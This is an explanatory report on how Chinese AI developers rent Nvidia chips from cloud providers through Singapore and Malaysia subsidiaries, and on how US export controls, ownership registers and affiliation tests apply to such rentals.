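# How Chinese companies rent AI chips from Western public clouds through Singapore and Malaysia subsidiaries, and what customer checks catch

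## Background: AI chips, cloud rental and US export controls

In offshore chip rental, a company pays to use AI chips in another country, inside a data center that someone else runs. Chinese technology companies have used it to access advanced chips from the American chipmaker Nvidia that US export rules stop them from buying. A subsidiary registered in Singapore or Malaysia can sign the rental contract, and the provider can be one of the big American clouds or a much smaller Asian firm. For years US rules did not clearly forbid this, but a rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts it.

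### Why training takes so many chips

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the model, a computer runs text through it, measures how badly it predicted the next piece of text, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process with more text. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and other AI chips can do thousands of these operations at once, which ordinary processors cannot.

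As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word). A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a real training run might get 40% of that. At that rate, the training would take about 2,900 years on one chip, or about fifteen weeks on ten thousand.

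Newer chips shorten training considerably. In its 2023 H100 datasheet, Nvidia projected how long clusters of thousands of chips would take to train a 395-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens. The model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token, would take seven days on the previous generation of chips and 20 hours on H100s. This vendor forecast is probably flattering, but even half the gain would explain why developers care so much about which generation they can get.

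Chips training a model must also exchange results at every step, because each holds only part of the model or the data. The connections between them therefore matter almost as much as the chips themselves. Nvidia lists a bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second for the link between H100s, and a separate network connects the servers. Ten thousand chips in one building are far more useful for a training run than the same number spread across several cities.

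### How a cloud rents them out

Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that cloud computing lets a customer anywhere use such chips over the internet without physical access to them. The customer opens an account, then picks a region (a group of data centers in one area) and a type of machine, such as a server with eight GPUs. The provider's software starts the machine, which stays in the data center, and issues the login details. The customer uploads data and code, runs the job, downloads the finished model and shuts the machine down. The provider charges by the hour or by the second until the machine is shut down.

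Hourly rental suits small jobs, but developers who need thousands of linked chips for months can seldom count on finding that many idle, so they reserve capacity in advance. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new Southeast Asian capacity under contracts of five to seven years.

The two kinds of provider that matter most here are US cloud companies and regional cloud operators. The US companies, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, rent all kinds of computing capacity to the public worldwide. Their parent companies also use AI chips for their own products and, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, rent out part of what they have. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from these and other cloud providers. Regional cloud operators are smaller companies, often based in Asia, that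 mainly rent out AI chips. One of them, Megaspeed in Singapore, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips into China, which would be hardware smuggling rather than renting out chips that stay outside the country.

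The two groups do not cover the whole market. Oracle and CoreWeave, both American, also rent out AI chips on a large scale. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", the industry's term for a company anywhere in the world that specialises in renting out AI chips. Nobody outside the industry knows how much of all this capacity Chinese customers use. According to Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026), if the providers track the figure, they do not publish it or, as far as King knows, share it with the US government.

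### Licenses, countries and lists

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover shipments out of the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another ("reexports") and transfers between parties within one foreign country ("in-country transfers"). They also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

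When the EAR require a license, the seller must get permission from BIS before sending the item. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. It may use "case-by-case review", weighing each application on its facts, or a "presumption of denial", which means an applicant should expect a refusal.

Whether an item needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going and who will receive or use it. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review (2026) counts 22 countries on it, including China, Russia and Iran. The list changes with the embargoes, and BIS removed Cambodia in February 2026. Macau is not on the list, so the chip rules always name it separately. Singapore and Malaysia are not on it either.

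Exports to organisations named on the Entity List need a license, wherever those organisations are. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* describes the list as the government's trade blacklist. Most Chinese companies are not on it. Companies under suspicion are not added automatically, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew criticism in November 2026 because his department had not listed Megaspeed.

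### Measuring a chip

A rule about "advanced" chips needs a number. The EAR use total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines in this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts that step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer's choice of format from distorting the comparison. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

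For the H100, in its standard data center version, Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A footnote explains that this figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros, and that the rate without it is half as high. BIS requires the figure without sparsity, so the starting point is 1,979 trillion operations, or 989.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps:

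2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same answer, since the speed halves as the length doubles.

Under the 2023 rule, a data center chip falls into the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. The H100's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold. The National Law Review puts Nvidia's later B200 at about 36,000 and the B300 at about 54,000.

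The "aggregate TPP" of a group of chips is the sum of their individual scores. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656, and a thousand H100s have 15.8 million. The measure is crude because it ignores memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it better for many AI jobs.

### The controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed license requirements on advanced AI chips for China, citing military modernisation and surveillance. In October 2023 it revised the thresholds to use total processing performance (TPP) and extended the controls to more countries. It also adopted the 2023 headquarters rule, under which exporters need a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the chips are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country (one under a US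 arms embargo, including China). In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits.

As conditions of the opening, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips before they leave. Baker McKenzie (2026) links the change to a 25% tariff, which President Trump ordered the same day, on chips that pass through the United States on their way to foreign buyers. BIS kept the presumption of denial for companies outside China that have a Chinese parent. A Chinese company might therefore get a license to receive an H200 in Shanghai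 but would probably be refused one for its subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia.

### Why Chinese companies look abroad

The H200 has been hard to get in China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports to favour domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which cites Reuters. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping licensed chips from the H200's generation, Hopper, to China. Hopper is two generations old, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, remain off limits, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

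China's leading AI developers increasingly accept that domestic chips are unlikely to catch up soon, and some have looked into renting Nvidia's Rubin chips in the cloud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. A November 2025 Financial Times article, republished by The Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, reported that Chinese companies were turning to local chips to answer users' requests, but most still preferred Nvidia's for training. Its unnamed sources described a steady rise in offshore training after April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold only in China.

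Chinese companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, according to The Irish Times, so a developer that wants to adapt a model to a Chinese client's records has to do it in China. Remote access still appears to supply a large share of China's total computing capacity. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that this share would be about 24% by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027, with roughly three-quarters of the current remote capacity in Southeast Asia. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* relays these figures from Deutsche Welle. The estimates could be far off because the providers have not published their own numbers.

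### Why Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore is the older data center hub. Malaysia had 34 data centers in early 2026 and 33 more on the way, according to the China-Global South Project. Many of the new ones are in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore, where power is fairly cheap and international submarine cables are within reach. Microsoft, Google and ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, have all invested in Malaysia. AWS, Microsoft and Google all run cloud regions in Singapore, and AWS and Microsoft have also opened regions in Malaysia. Not every region offers every chip, but customers can rent outside their own country, so a Singapore company can open an account and choose machines on another continent.

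Singapore and Malaysia's proximity to China helps Chinese companies a little. The only available figure comes from a commentator's newsletter, kdwalmsley's *"Experts" wrong again*, which puts the round trip for data between Shantou, in southern China, and Singapore at 32.7 milliseconds. Training would tolerate a far longer delay, because the heavy data traffic is between chips inside the data center. Short delays matter more for serving users. Engineers in China also benefit from sharing a time zone with the machines they look after.

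Company law in Singapore and Malaysia makes it easy for a Chinese company to set up a subsidiary. Both countries generally let foreigners own all the shares of a private company, though both require at least one director who lives locally. The subsidiary is a separate legal person, so it can hold a bank account and sign a cloud contract in its own name even when its Chinese parent owns every share.

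Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for high-performance US AI chips that enter or leave the country, as Wong reported in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. The permits cover the movement of chips, so they do not restrict the use of a server that arrives lawfully in Johor and is then used to train a model for engineers in China. US rules allow the chip to be in Malaysia, and a company that could not have bought it can still use its computing power. This raises the questions of how far export law can reach the rental service and how much the cloud provider can find out about who is really using it.

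## Why renting a chip was not treated as exporting it

American export controls apply to items, meaning goods, software and technical information that someone sends abroad or passes to someone else. A company that rents a server in Johor receives only the use of it. In 2009, BIS took the view that a provider of this kind of service exports nothing to its customer, and it issued no general rule to the contrary until November 2026. During that time, it tightened the controls on chips several times without directly addressing rental.

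### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

In October 2008 BIS received a letter asking how the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied three months later in an advisory opinion, which is an official answer about one set of facts, without the force of a regulation. It wrote that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

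A provider that sends a customer unpublished manuals, or controlled software that is not publicly available, is exporting those items, and the ordinary rules apply to them. But the provider is not the exporter of what the customer produces on the machines and then takes abroad, such as an AI developer's trained model, because the customer gets the main benefit. And because the cloud service itself lies outside the EAR, the provider has no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

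BIS made an exception for weapons. One part of the EAR restricts what Americans may do for others, even if no controlled item is transferred. An American company needs a license for any service that it knows will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, and BIS held that this includes cloud computing. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider can need a license even without proof that its service will assist such work.

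In the same opinion, BIS also addressed an obscure rule that bears on AI chips. Exporters could ship certain computers without a license as long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or remotely. BIS said that this condition still applied to a computer in a cloud provider's data center, even though the provider's service was outside the EAR. But it set the condition aside for clouds that spread each job over a changing set of computers, because nobody could tell which user had used which computer.

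So BIS could already restrict remote use by attaching a condition to the hardware. It gave up this method for cloud computing for practical reasons, but those reasons are weak for AI training, where a customer may reserve the same thousand linked chips for a year. BIS had also warned that its answer might change if any facts differed from those in the letter.

Five years later, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that foreign customers run on an American server without downloading it. Because no copy leaves the server, no software is exported, and BIS saw no basis for requiring a license even when foreign governments used restricted encryption programs this way. BIS acknowledged that some technology might be exported in the process. DeButts (2014) counted this as the third BIS opinion on cloud services and thought it completed the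 explanation of how providers could lawfully serve customers abroad without export authorisation.

### The words "for an entity"

The headquarters rule took effect on 17 November 2023, and its reach depends on the words "for an entity". A Singapore subsidiary that buys chips for its own servers in Johor is clearly such an entity if its parent is Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security included in the text the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud or data server provider located in another country. The drafters were evidently thinking about cloud computing, but the company in their example runs the machines and is not a customer renting them.

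Suppose a Malaysian operator with no Chinese owners buys the chips instead and rents them to the subsidiary. In ordinary English, the chips could be "for" the subsidiary, especially if the operator ordered them to fill a contract with that one customer. The main argument against this reading is that the rule requires a license for sending an item, and the operator is the company that receives it. BIS had been telling the industry for fourteen years that a cloud customer receives only a service, and it would presumably have said so if it meant to abandon that position.

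In the same document, BIS asked for comments on what further regulation might be warranted for customers who develop large AI models at providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), which rent out raw computing capacity. It also asked how a provider could recognise such customers. These questions suggest that the rule did not already cover the Chinese ones, although BIS was asking about dangerous models in general and may have wanted powers beyond those it had. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) advised clients that the rule imposed no restrictions on IaaS providers. Three months later, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring American providers to verify who their foreign customers were, rather than to refuse them.

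Lawyers looking back in November 2026 differed in how firmly they said that renting a chip had not counted as exporting it. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls had not barred data centers from offering remote access to places where the chips themselves would need a license. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) called the matter "less settled". The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording covered some rentals from the start.

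It is probably safest to say that BIS had never published a statement that the headquarters rule covered renting, and that its older opinions suggested it did not. But those opinions dealt with the provider's service, not with whether a shipment of chips to the provider was "for" a particular customer.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the warning of May 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send the most advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for favoured countries and an approval route for trusted data center operators. It also controlled the unpublished weights (trained parameters) of advanced AI models.

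The controls on weights could have affected companies renting chips abroad. A developer might have trained a closed model on rented chips in Malaysia, without anyone exporting a chip to the developer, and then needed a license to move the weights to China. But the effect would have been limited because many Chinese developers publish their weights.

Most of the rule's requirements were due to begin on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told the agency not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS did not formally rescind the rule for another eighteen months, so the text stayed in the regulations until then, which later caused problems.

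BIS issued three guidance documents alongside the announcement, as Kirkland & Ellis (2025) list them. One concerned Chinese-made chips and another the diversion of American ones. The third was a policy statement on training AI models, which BIS (2025) presented as "an update to previous advisory opinions". It warned that a license may be necessary in these situations:

- A company exports advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider that it knows will use them to train models for parties with headquarters in China or another D:5 country.
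- A provider that already has the chips transfers them within the country to someone who will train models for such parties.
- An American person or company supports that training or performs any service that may assist it.

In all of these situations, BIS requires a license only if the company also has "knowledge" that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence end use or end user. Without that condition, the situations would cover a large part of the offshore rental business. A provider does not need a license to help train a shopping assistant just because it knows its customer is Chinese.

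BIS had said in the same statement that access to advanced chips for training could enable military-intelligence and weapons uses in China. It told companies not to "self-blind", meaning they could not avoid the license requirement by refusing to look. It also reserved the option of putting a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if the company had broken no rule. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the documents are not regulations, but that together they set new standards for what a company should know and how carefully it should check. Ordinary commercial rental therefore still appeared lawful, but it carried a risk that providers could not easily measure.

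The statement also covered only training, so a Chinese company that rented chips just to answer its users' questions was outside its terms. Its warning about American persons applied directly to AWS, Microsoft and Google, while a Malaysian operator with no American staff was less exposed to it.

### Conditions and clarifications in 2026

The January 2026 rule that opened a path for H200 sales to China set new requirements about remote users. A license applicant must give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of remote customers expected to rent the chips who are located, or have their ultimate parent, in China, Macau, Russia or any of five other countries. The applicant must also describe the recipient's know-your-customer procedures. If the recipient rents out computing, it must commit not to pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless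 BIS agrees.

As in the 2009 opinion, BIS restricted use through a condition on the hardware. This works only when the hardware needs a license. A Malaysian operator without a Chinese parent generally needed no US license for its H200s before November 2026, so the new disclosure requirement did not apply to its customers. As a result, BIS could learn more about the remote users of a licensed data center in Shanghai than about the remote users of an unlicensed one in Johor.

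The leftover text of the Diffusion Rule had confused the industry. For the most advanced chips, that rule had moved the 2023 headquarters requirement from its original place in the regulations into the new worldwide license requirement. Crowell & Moring (2026) describe uncertainty about whether BIS, when it stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, had also stopped enforcing the headquarters requirement within it. If it had, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could have bought the chips.

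BIS answered on 31 May 2026 with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which confirmed that the requirement had applied all along, both inside and outside China, and that it depends on a company's ultimate parent. Non-enforcement covered only exports that fell outside this older requirement. BIS added that, until further notice, "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance, but it did not define "bona fide".

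The guidance also did not mention rental. It refers in one place to exporting chips "to" entities with a Chinese parent and in another to chips "for" them, but does not indicate that "for" is broader. A provider could reasonably infer that BIS was still thinking about whoever received the chips. However, the lack of any mention of rental is weak evidence, and the industry's question had been about subsidiaries buying chips.

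### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress had also been trying to close the gap through legislation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, authorises BIS to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list and let BIS issue licenses and impose penalties for it (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). Commerce could require a license if it determined that using the equipment might pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The act would not by itself ban offshore rental, and BIS would still have to write the rules.

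Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the House bill, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. The House passed H.R. 2683 on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Lawler had brought it up under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and neither has become law.

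NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported that the Senate had still not passed the House bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 17 November 2026. The annual defence bill offered a last chance to pass it this year. On 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three other chip measures to the defence bill, which Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* names as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. If the Senate does not pass the House bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

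The bill does not settle whether rental was already lawful. Wise wrote in January 2026 that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, and that cloud companies had built their compliance around this for nearly twenty years. BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, as WilmerHale point out. This counts against the claim that the 2023 rule already covered rentals. But agencies often ask for legislation to remove a doubt, and a bill that has not passed is poor evidence of what an older statute means.

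### One subsidiary and three contracts

Suppose a Chinese AI developer wholly owns a Singapore subsidiary. The developer is not on the Entity List and has no known military connections. In July 2026, the subsidiary wants to use 1,000 H100s in Johor for a year.

If a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary buys the chips, the seller needs a US license, even for a single H100, and should expect a refusal. The requirement depends on the buyer's ultimate parent, so being incorporated in Singapore and keeping the chips out of China does not remove it.

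If the subsidiary rents cloud hours instead, the provider needs no license on the usual reading of the rules at that time, because the provider owns the machines and already has them in its data center, and the subsidiary receives a service. A thousand chips running day and night for a year supply 8.76 million chip-hours under either contract, so opposite license rules applied to the same amount of computing. The provider would still need a license if it knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use, and American sanctions might separately forbid the deal. It would also risk BIS later reading "for an entity" more broadly, especially if it had bought the chips with this customer in mind.

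Leasing a whole data center, with the 1,000 chips installed, is much harder to classify. The operator can argue that it is selling the same service on a larger scale, since it keeps title to the servers and maintains them while the tenant only sends data and collects results. But the 2009 opinion concerned customers who shared a pool of machines. BIS had relied on the difficulty of telling who was using which computer, and that difficulty does not arise with a single tenant.

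The EAR also treat a change of end user within a country as a transfer, which can require a license even if nobody sells or moves the chips. An ordinary cloud customer can fall outside this rule because the EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and the customer uses the chips without receiving them. Without that distinction, every new cloud customer might count as a transfer, and the 2009 opinion would make no sense. A tenant that controls the building, decides who may enter and can keep the servers when the lease ends has arguably received the chips, whatever the contract calls the arrangement. BIS had published no clear answer by mid-2026 for a tenant with exclusive use but no physical control.

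## What a Singapore or Malaysia subsidiary changes, and how ownership is traced

An offshore subsidiary is a separate legal person, so when it rents AI chips, it is formally the cloud provider's customer. If it stops paying, the provider can normally claim only against the subsidiary, unless the parent has guaranteed the debt. The contract need not name the parent, even if the parent's engineers in China run every job.

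The subsidiary is also taxed separately from its parent. Singapore and Malaysia treat a company as resident for tax if its directors manage and control it there, so a company can be registered in Singapore without being tax resident there. The headline corporate tax rate is 17% in Singapore, 24% in Malaysia and 25% in China. If the subsidiary rents chips for its parent's use, the tax authorities expect the parent to pay it roughly a market price. Those payments should appear in both companies' accounts, though a cloud provider would not normally see them.

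A Singapore or Malaysia subsidiary matters a great deal under a US export rule based on where the chips are going, but makes no difference under the headquarters rule.

### Ordinary reasons for having one

Chinese technology companies were opening Singapore subsidiaries well before the chip controls of October 2022. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mapped their AI-related links with Southeast Asia over roughly the decade to 2021. Subsidiaries, offices, laboratories and other physical presence were the most common type of link, and most of the links were in Singapore. The companies gained customers, staff and data, and Beijing's 2017 AI plan urged Chinese firms to "go out" into the world economy. Because these links predate the chip controls, a Singapore address is weak evidence that a company is trying to avoid the controls.

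Two Chinese model developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 have disclosed units of this kind. *Manus to Meta a Singapore shortcut*, by taocomms, lists Jingsheng Hengxing Technology Pte. Ltd. as a Singapore company in the group of Zhipu, the Beijing developer also known as Z.ai. According to Zhipu's prospectus, which the article quotes, the group keeps personal data from its Chinese operations in China and data that its overseas companies collect through the Z.ai website in Singapore. Keeping the two apart makes it easier to comply with Chinese limits on moving data abroad and with foreign customers' requirements.

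The other developer, MiniMax, has a more elaborate structure. Its parent is a Cayman Islands company, founded in June 2021, though Caixin's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026) describes the business as Shanghai-based. Chinese start-ups often use a Cayman parent because foreign investors know the law there and can buy shares in it easily. MiniMax wholly owns six main operating subsidiaries, two of them in Singapore:

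- Subsup Pte. Ltd., founded in September 2022, runs AI products for users.
- Nanonoble Pte. Ltd., founded in March 2024, runs similar products and the platform through which other businesses pay to use MiniMax's models.

MiniMax assigns model research and development to companies in Shanghai and Beijing. By this description, the Singapore units exist to serve customers. But a one-line description of a subsidiary's business does not show which company in the group pays for training.

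MiniMax has also disclosed cloud purchases, but from a Chinese provider, Alibaba Cloud. It bought $40,000 of services in 2022 and $58.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. A MiniMax subsidiary signed a further agreement running to the end of 2028, and the two sides revised its yearly limits in August 2026.

The figures are public largely because Alibaba is a shareholder. Hong Kong's listing rules require companies to disclose continuing deals with connected parties. A Chinese developer that rented from AWS or Google Cloud would have no such duty if neither company held shares in the other. Hong Kong prospectuses also often identify large suppliers only by a letter. A filing that names no US cloud company is therefore poor evidence that the developer doesn't use one.

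### What the company registers record

Anyone can buy a Singapore company's profile for a few dollars from the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), which runs the register. The profile lists its registered address, line of business, share capital, directors and shareholders. The Companies Commission of Malaysia, known by its Malay initials SSM, sells similar profiles.

These shareholders are the legal owners, but they may hold the shares for somebody else. If a Cayman company owns all of a Singapore subsidiary, the profile names the Cayman company, but the public usually can't trace ownership further because the Cayman Islands do not publish shareholder registers. Both countries require a local director, who may be a nominee, often supplied by the firm that handles the company's paperwork. Since 2025, Singapore companies have had to tell ACRA whom their nominee directors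 and shareholders act for. The public can find out that someone is a nominee, but not whom they act for.

The subsidiary's accounts can be more useful than its profile. Accounting standards in both countries require a company to disclose its parent and, if different, whoever ultimately controls it. Private companies with a corporate shareholder generally have to file accounts, and the public can buy copies. A note in those accounts may therefore identify a parent in Shenzhen that is not in the list of shareholders. But accounts come out months after the year they cover, so a new subsidiary won't have any yet.

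Both countries also keep registers of beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control a company:

| | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Central register since | 2020 | 2024 |
| Usual ownership threshold | More than 25% of shares or votes | At least 20% of shares or votes |
| Control without that stake | Included | Included |
| Open to the general public | No | No |

Police, tax and other authorities can use these registers, but a cloud provider cannot simply look a customer up in them. It has to ask the customer for the same information and decide whether to believe the answer.

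Even full access to these registers would not settle every case under the US rules. Governments set them up mainly to fight money laundering, and they are meant to identify people. If thousands of investors own a Chinese company and none has more than 5%, its Malaysian subsidiary may have no beneficial owner by shareholding. The subsidiary would then report whoever exercises control, perhaps a senior manager. That entry could be accurate without recording where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

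### Four tests of affiliation

**Place of registration** is the easiest test to apply, because the company register shows it immediately. It is also the easiest to satisfy, because a Chinese company can set up a Singapore subsidiary in days.

**The location of the ultimate parent's headquarters** is the test in the 2023 headquarters rule. To apply it, an exporter traces ownership up to the top company and finds out where its head office is, which a commentary on Mondaq advises doing before shipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the 2026 remote access rule uses the same test and treats Hong Kong as part of China. A holding company in Hong Kong therefore does not take its subsidiaries outside the rule.

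The May 2026 guidance from BIS repeats the words "headquartered" and "ultimate parent company" but doesn't define either, and it gives no percentage at which a shareholder becomes a parent. These gaps hardly matter for a wholly owned subsidiary, but they matter a good deal when no shareholder has a majority, or when a company's registered office, board and engineers are in three different countries.

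MiniMax's Singapore subsidiaries belong to a company registered in the Cayman Islands, and neither Singapore nor the Cayman Islands is in Country Group D:5. The subsidiaries still meet the headquarters test if MiniMax's headquarters is in Shanghai, as Caixin's description suggests.

Under the **fifty percent ownership** test, which the US Treasury has long used for sanctions, a company generally counts as blocked if blocked parties together own at least half of it. Anyone who knows all the shareholdings can add them up and get a definite answer, but a holder can avoid the test by keeping only 49%.

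**Control** means the power to direct a company, through votes, board seats, contracts or other means. It can differ widely from ownership. Tiger Brokers reports that Alibaba held 13.66% of MiniMax's shares in December 2025 but only 3.64% of the votes, because the founders' shares carry ten votes each. Until mid-2025 MiniMax also controlled one of its Shanghai companies by contract, without owning any of it. The registered shareholders were the founder Yan Junjie and an employee. Chinese businesses commonly use this arrangement where the law limits foreign ownership. Anyone applying an ownership test to the register would have missed the company's connection to MiniMax.

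The 2026 remote access rule uses more than one of these tests. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on where its end users are headquartered. BIS also expects exporters to keep records of whether a data center's customers are directly or indirectly "owned or controlled" by persons related to D:5 countries or Macau, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data center may therefore have to report a customer's Chinese ownership even when the customer's headquarters does not trigger the license requirement.

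### The Affiliates Rule

For most of the Entity List's history, BIS applied the restrictions to a listed company and any part of it that was not "legally distinct", such as a branch. A subsidiary was legally distinct, so the restrictions did not cover it unless BIS listed it by name. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary, which BIS would have to find and add to the list. BIS complained of this in the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025.

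Under the rule set out in the Federal Register (2025), Entity List restrictions automatically extend to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. The rule also covers companies owned by parties on a separate list of military end users, or by certain people and companies under US sanctions. The stakes of different listed owners are added together. In BIS's example, listed Company A owns 35% of Company C and listed Company B owns 15%, so the rule covers C. If A and B face different restrictions, the stricter ones apply to C.

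BIS then adds a Company D, half owned by C. D also falls under the rule, even though A and B's combined indirect share in it is only 25%. Once a company reaches the 50% threshold, its whole stake in the next company down counts as restricted ownership. The rule does not multiply percentages down the chain, as an investor would to work out a share of the profits.

Control alone does not trigger the rule. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* notes that a listed company with a 49% stake and most of the board seats would be below the threshold. BIS does, however, treat large minority stakes and shared directors as a "red flag" that calls for further checks. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of its customer, but cannot find out how much, must resolve the question, apply for a license or find an exception that fits. Exporters are liable even for honest mistakes. BIS nevertheless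 expected the Entity List and military end user changes together to bring in only about 200 extra license applications a year, which seems few for a worldwide rule. Many sellers would probably drop a customer with a listed owner rather than apply.

The rule was in force for six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) then suspended it until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports in return. BIS has now extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 to match the truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule's text is unchanged and its requirements will return when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again.

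The Affiliates Rule is suspended and does not apply in December 2026. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the "legally distinct" standard applies again during the suspension. Crowell & Moring maintain that exporters must still resolve the red flag about unknown ownership percentages. That is hard to reconcile with the suspension, which covers the part of the regulations containing the red flag, and BIS created the red flag in the same rule. Even under the "legally distinct" standard, exporters may not deal with a company they have reason to know is a front for a listed one, whoever owns it. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* summarises BIS's answers to exporters' questions on this point.

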